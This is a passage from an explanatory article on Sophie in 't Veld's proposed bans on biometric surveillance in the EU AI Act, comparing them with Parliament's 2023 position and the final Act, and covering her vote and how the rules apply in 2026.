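The amendment reads as satire on profiling. It applies to politicians the same language of risk and personality traits that the Commission had used for police software, apparently to make them consider how they would feel about being profiled. This is an interpretation, as no explanation from in 't Veld is known.

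The amendment is more likely satirical than literal. Constituencies do not buy software, and amendment 1317 would have banned much of what the screening involves, since it prohibits inferring hidden traits from behavioural data. There is still a case for reading the amendment literally. The rapporteurs had proposed to make two other uses of AI in elections high-risk, influencing voters and counting ballots, and an entry on screening candidates would have fitted beside them. Such an entry would have placed requirements on the software rather than endorsing it.

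## How much of this became law, and how did she judge the result?

Parliament's position of June 2023 contained most of the bans that in 't Veld had proposed, usually in a narrower form. The final Act kept Parliament's ban on scraping faces but cut back the others. It allows the police to use live facial recognition in three situations and to search recorded footage in many more. In 't Veld voted for the Act in March 2024, but Parliament voted on the agreement as a whole, so her vote does not show what she thought of the rules on facial recognition.

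### The three texts compared

The third column follows the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the text the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. The last column follows the Act as published in 2024.

| Practice | In 't Veld's amendments | Parliament's position | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI in public spaces | Ban on sale and use, for everyone | Ban on use, for everyone | Ban on police use, with three exceptions |
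| Post RBI in public spaces | Same ban as for real-time RBI | Ban, except for a specific serious offence with judicial authorisation | High-risk; police may use it for any criminal offence, in most cases with authorisation |
| Emotion recognition | Ban, except for health purposes | Ban in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
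| Biometric categorisation | Ban on inferring traits that are hidden, complex or not determined by the data | Ban on categorising people by sensitive or protected attributes, except in approved therapy with consent | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exemption for some police work |
| Predictive policing | Ban on assessing people's risk of offending and on predicting crimes from profiles, traits or past behaviour | Nearly the same ban | Ban on predicting that a person will offend, if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
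| Untargeted scraping | Ban for all biometric databases | Ban for facial recognition databases | Same as Parliament's |

### Parliament's position of June 2023

LIBE and IMCO approved their report on 11 May 2023 by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The roll call in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2023) shows that in 't Veld voted in favour, as did Hahn, Tudorache and Thun und Hohenstein. Three other Renew members abstained. Members from all seven political groups had agreed to the bans beforehand, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023).

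The EPP tried to restore three police exceptions in the plenary vote on 14 June. Parliament rejected them (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*), and an EPP recital lost by 233 votes to 327. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists separate votes on the real-time ban and the rule for post RBI, and members kept both. Parliament then adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the trilogues began the same evening (Agence Europe, *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*). These totals do not show how in 't Veld voted, so her committee vote is better evidence that she supported the text.

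On live identification, Parliament went almost as far as her amendment 1235. Parliament removed the words that limited the ban to the police, so the ban would have covered shops and other private users too. But it would have banned only the use of such systems, so companies could still have sold them.

Parliament's rule on recordings was further from her proposal, and oddly drafted. Police could have searched recorded footage only in connection with a serious offence "as defined in Article 83(1)" of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article lists the areas of crime in which the EU can set minimum rules, including terrorism, human trafficking, drug trafficking, money laundering and corruption, but not murder. Read literally, Parliament's text would have let police search station footage for a money launderer but not for a man who had killed his neighbour. They also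 could not have searched it for a missing child unless they already suspected one of the listed crimes. Parliament probably borrowed an existing list without intending these results.

Two of the bans that in 't Veld proposed are in neither Parliament's list of prohibited practices nor the final Act. One would have stopped the police from using private biometric databases, and the other would have stopped border authorities from profiling people entering the EU.

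### The deal of December 2023

The governments wanted exceptions for the police, while Parliament's negotiators had a mandate for a complete ban. After three days of talks, the two sides reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament gave up the complete ban but obtained stricter conditions on police use than the Commission had proposed.

The final Act allows the police to use real-time RBI in public spaces only where this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

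- to search for missing persons or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
- to locate or identify someone suspected of one of 16 types of offence, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years.

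The exception for suspects covers half as many types of offence as the Commission proposed and requires that they be punishable by a longer sentence. The list includes murder, rape and armed robbery, but no longer fraud or product piracy. The exception for terrorism is arguably wider, because the attack need only be foreseeable, not imminent.

The Act keeps the Commission's national opt-in, limits on time and place, and rule on prior authorisation, and adds further conditions. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In urgent cases they may start without authorisation, but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. They may search only for specific people, and may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

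One of the data protection authorities' main objections was that an exception could become permanent, and these conditions make that harder. The other objection still applies because the cameras must process the face of everyone who walks past. The final ban covers only the police, as the Commission had proposed.

The negotiators also cut back three other bans. They removed law enforcement and border management from Parliament's ban on emotion recognition, so a lie detector like iBorderCtrl is high-risk rather than prohibited. The ban still applies to employers, but with a safety exception that in 't Veld's amendment lacked and that may cover cameras that monitor drivers' attention.

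On biometric categorisation, the final Act replaced a general reference to sensitive or protected attributes with a closed list that omits sex. Parliament's text would probably have banned a billboard camera that infers the sex of passers-by, but the final Act permits it under the rules for high-risk systems. All three texts prohibit a company from inferring a job applicant's sexual orientation from her face.

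The word "solely" accounts for most of the change to the predictive policing ban. The final ban applies if software bases its prediction that a person will offend solely on profiling or on personality traits. If a police force adds the person's criminal record to the calculation, it can argue that the system is high-risk rather than banned. This wording meets the objection about parole boards, but it also permits many of the systems in 't Veld wanted to prohibit, because police software rarely ignores past offences.

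### A suspect in a railway station

Suppose the police know the name and face of a man wanted for a serious stabbing and believe he uses a particular railway station. They want to look for him using facial recognition on the station's live cameras. Amendment 1235 and Parliament's position would both have prevented this. The final Act allows it because grievous bodily injury is one of the 16 types of offence that can justify such a search, provided that the country has passed the necessary law, the offence carries a long enough sentence and a judge or independent authority agrees.

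The police then want to search the previous week's footage for him. In 't Veld's amendment would almost certainly have banned this too. Parliament's text would have banned it for an ordinary stabbing, but allowed it with judicial authorisation if he were wanted for drug trafficking. The final Act allows it in either case. The police must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority can grant it if the courts can review that authority's decisions.

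The rules for live and recorded images differ more for minor crimes. If footage shows an unknown man stealing a suitcase, the police may not use live identification to find him, because theft is not on the list. But they may compare a still from the recording with a database of faces. The Act does not require authorisation for this, because it exempts the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

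### The dispute of January 2024

That exception and the lack of a limit to serious crimes caused a dispute after the deal. Parliament announced in its press release of 9 December 2023 that the police could use post RBI only in a targeted search for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The Council then drew up the full legal text, dated 22 December.

Hahn objected that this text let police use facial recognition on recordings without court approval, which she said was not in the original agreement. She called it an "attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Pirate Party, said the text no longer limited this use to serious crimes. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, he warned that cities could use the technology to drive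 out homeless people for trespassing or to prosecute graffiti sprayers. He added that the text did not rule out facial recognition among demonstrators, which German police had used after the G20 summit in Hamburg.

Both objections are largely correct about the published Act. It requires a link to a criminal offence, but the offence need not be serious. Its exception for initial identification covers searches to find out who an unknown person is, one of the most common reasons to search a recording. Hahn's objection needs qualifying, because the police still need authorisation to search for a suspect they have already identified.

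The negotiators' side defended the Act mostly in general terms. After the final vote, Renew Europe's *AI Act Parliament approves landmark deal for worlds first horizontal AI laws* (2024) described it as a law under which "fundamental rights are protected" and humans remain in control. A more specific defence is that the Act forbids untargeted police use of post RBI, limits each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and lets countries adopt stricter rules. The Law Enforcement Directive also continues to apply, so a search that the Act permits could still be unlawful if it is not strictly necessary, which might well protect a homeless man accused of trespassing.

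There is also a reasonable case for treating initial identification differently. Comparing one picture of a thief with a police database resembles a fingerprint check, and intrudes much less on other people than following a known suspect through a city's cameras. The case is weaker at a demonstration. If somebody throws a bottle, the police may have good grounds to identify that person, but if they interpret "potential suspects" broadly, they could also identify many peaceful demonstrators. The Act lets the police make that judgement at first, whereas Parliament would have required a judge.

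Breyer's claim about live identification is less convincing. He argued that governments could justify permanent surveillance of any public space because more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences. That number does not show that a search in a particular station is necessary, and the Act requires each search to be limited in time and place. Permanent surveillance would require a series of authorities to ignore those limits.

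### How in 't Veld voted on the result

The LIBE and IMCO committees endorsed the agreement on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. These totals do not show how in 't Veld voted. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists her among the 523 members who voted in favour in plenary on 13 March, with 46 against and 49 abstentions.

Other critics of facial recognition were divided on the Act. Hahn and Körner abstained with five other Renew members, and Breyer voted against it with the three Czech Pirates. Thun und Hohenstein, who had signed amendment 1235 with in 't Veld, voted for it. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that 22 Dutch members voted for the Act and 4 against. All four opponents sat with the right-wing ECR group or with no group. In 't Veld's vote was therefore unremarkable for a Dutch or Renew member.

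She may still have objected to the police exceptions. Members had to accept or reject the whole agreement, which also covered general-purpose AI, product safety and many high-risk uses. Rejecting it would not have restored Parliament's complete ban, and would have left police facial recognition to data protection law and national law. A member who still wanted everything in amendment 1235 could have voted for the Act as an improvement on that, or opposed it, as Breyer did, for fear that regulating the practice would make it normal.

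The vote shows that in 't Veld preferred this Act to no Act, or at least was not willing to help defeat it. It is unclear whether she gave her reasons in a speech, an interview or a written explanation. Neither Renew's praise nor Hahn's criticism can be taken as her own view, since seven Renew members abstained and Hahn voted differently from her.

### The rules in 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but each country decides whether to let its police use live identification under the exceptions. This has been contentious in Italy, where the Chamber of Deputies halted a vote on a new facial recognition and video surveillance law on 30 July 2026 after criticism from the opposition, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). The next day, Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported that the EU had warned Italy that using AI to monitor citizens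 would breach the Act.

The warning shows that the compromise restricts governments as well as giving them options. A national law can permit live identification for any or all of the three purposes in the Act, but not for general surveillance. Under in 't Veld's amendments, Italy would have had no exception to write into its law.

The rules on recordings are further from taking effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act regulates post RBI through those duties rather than its list of bans, so the delay affects both the 48-hour rule on authorisation and the rule against untargeted searches.

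Until then, the police in the station example need authorisation under the Act to look for their suspect on live cameras, but only the Law Enforcement Directive and national law restrict their search of last week's footage. Some forces may have even longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, unless a system's design changes significantly before then.
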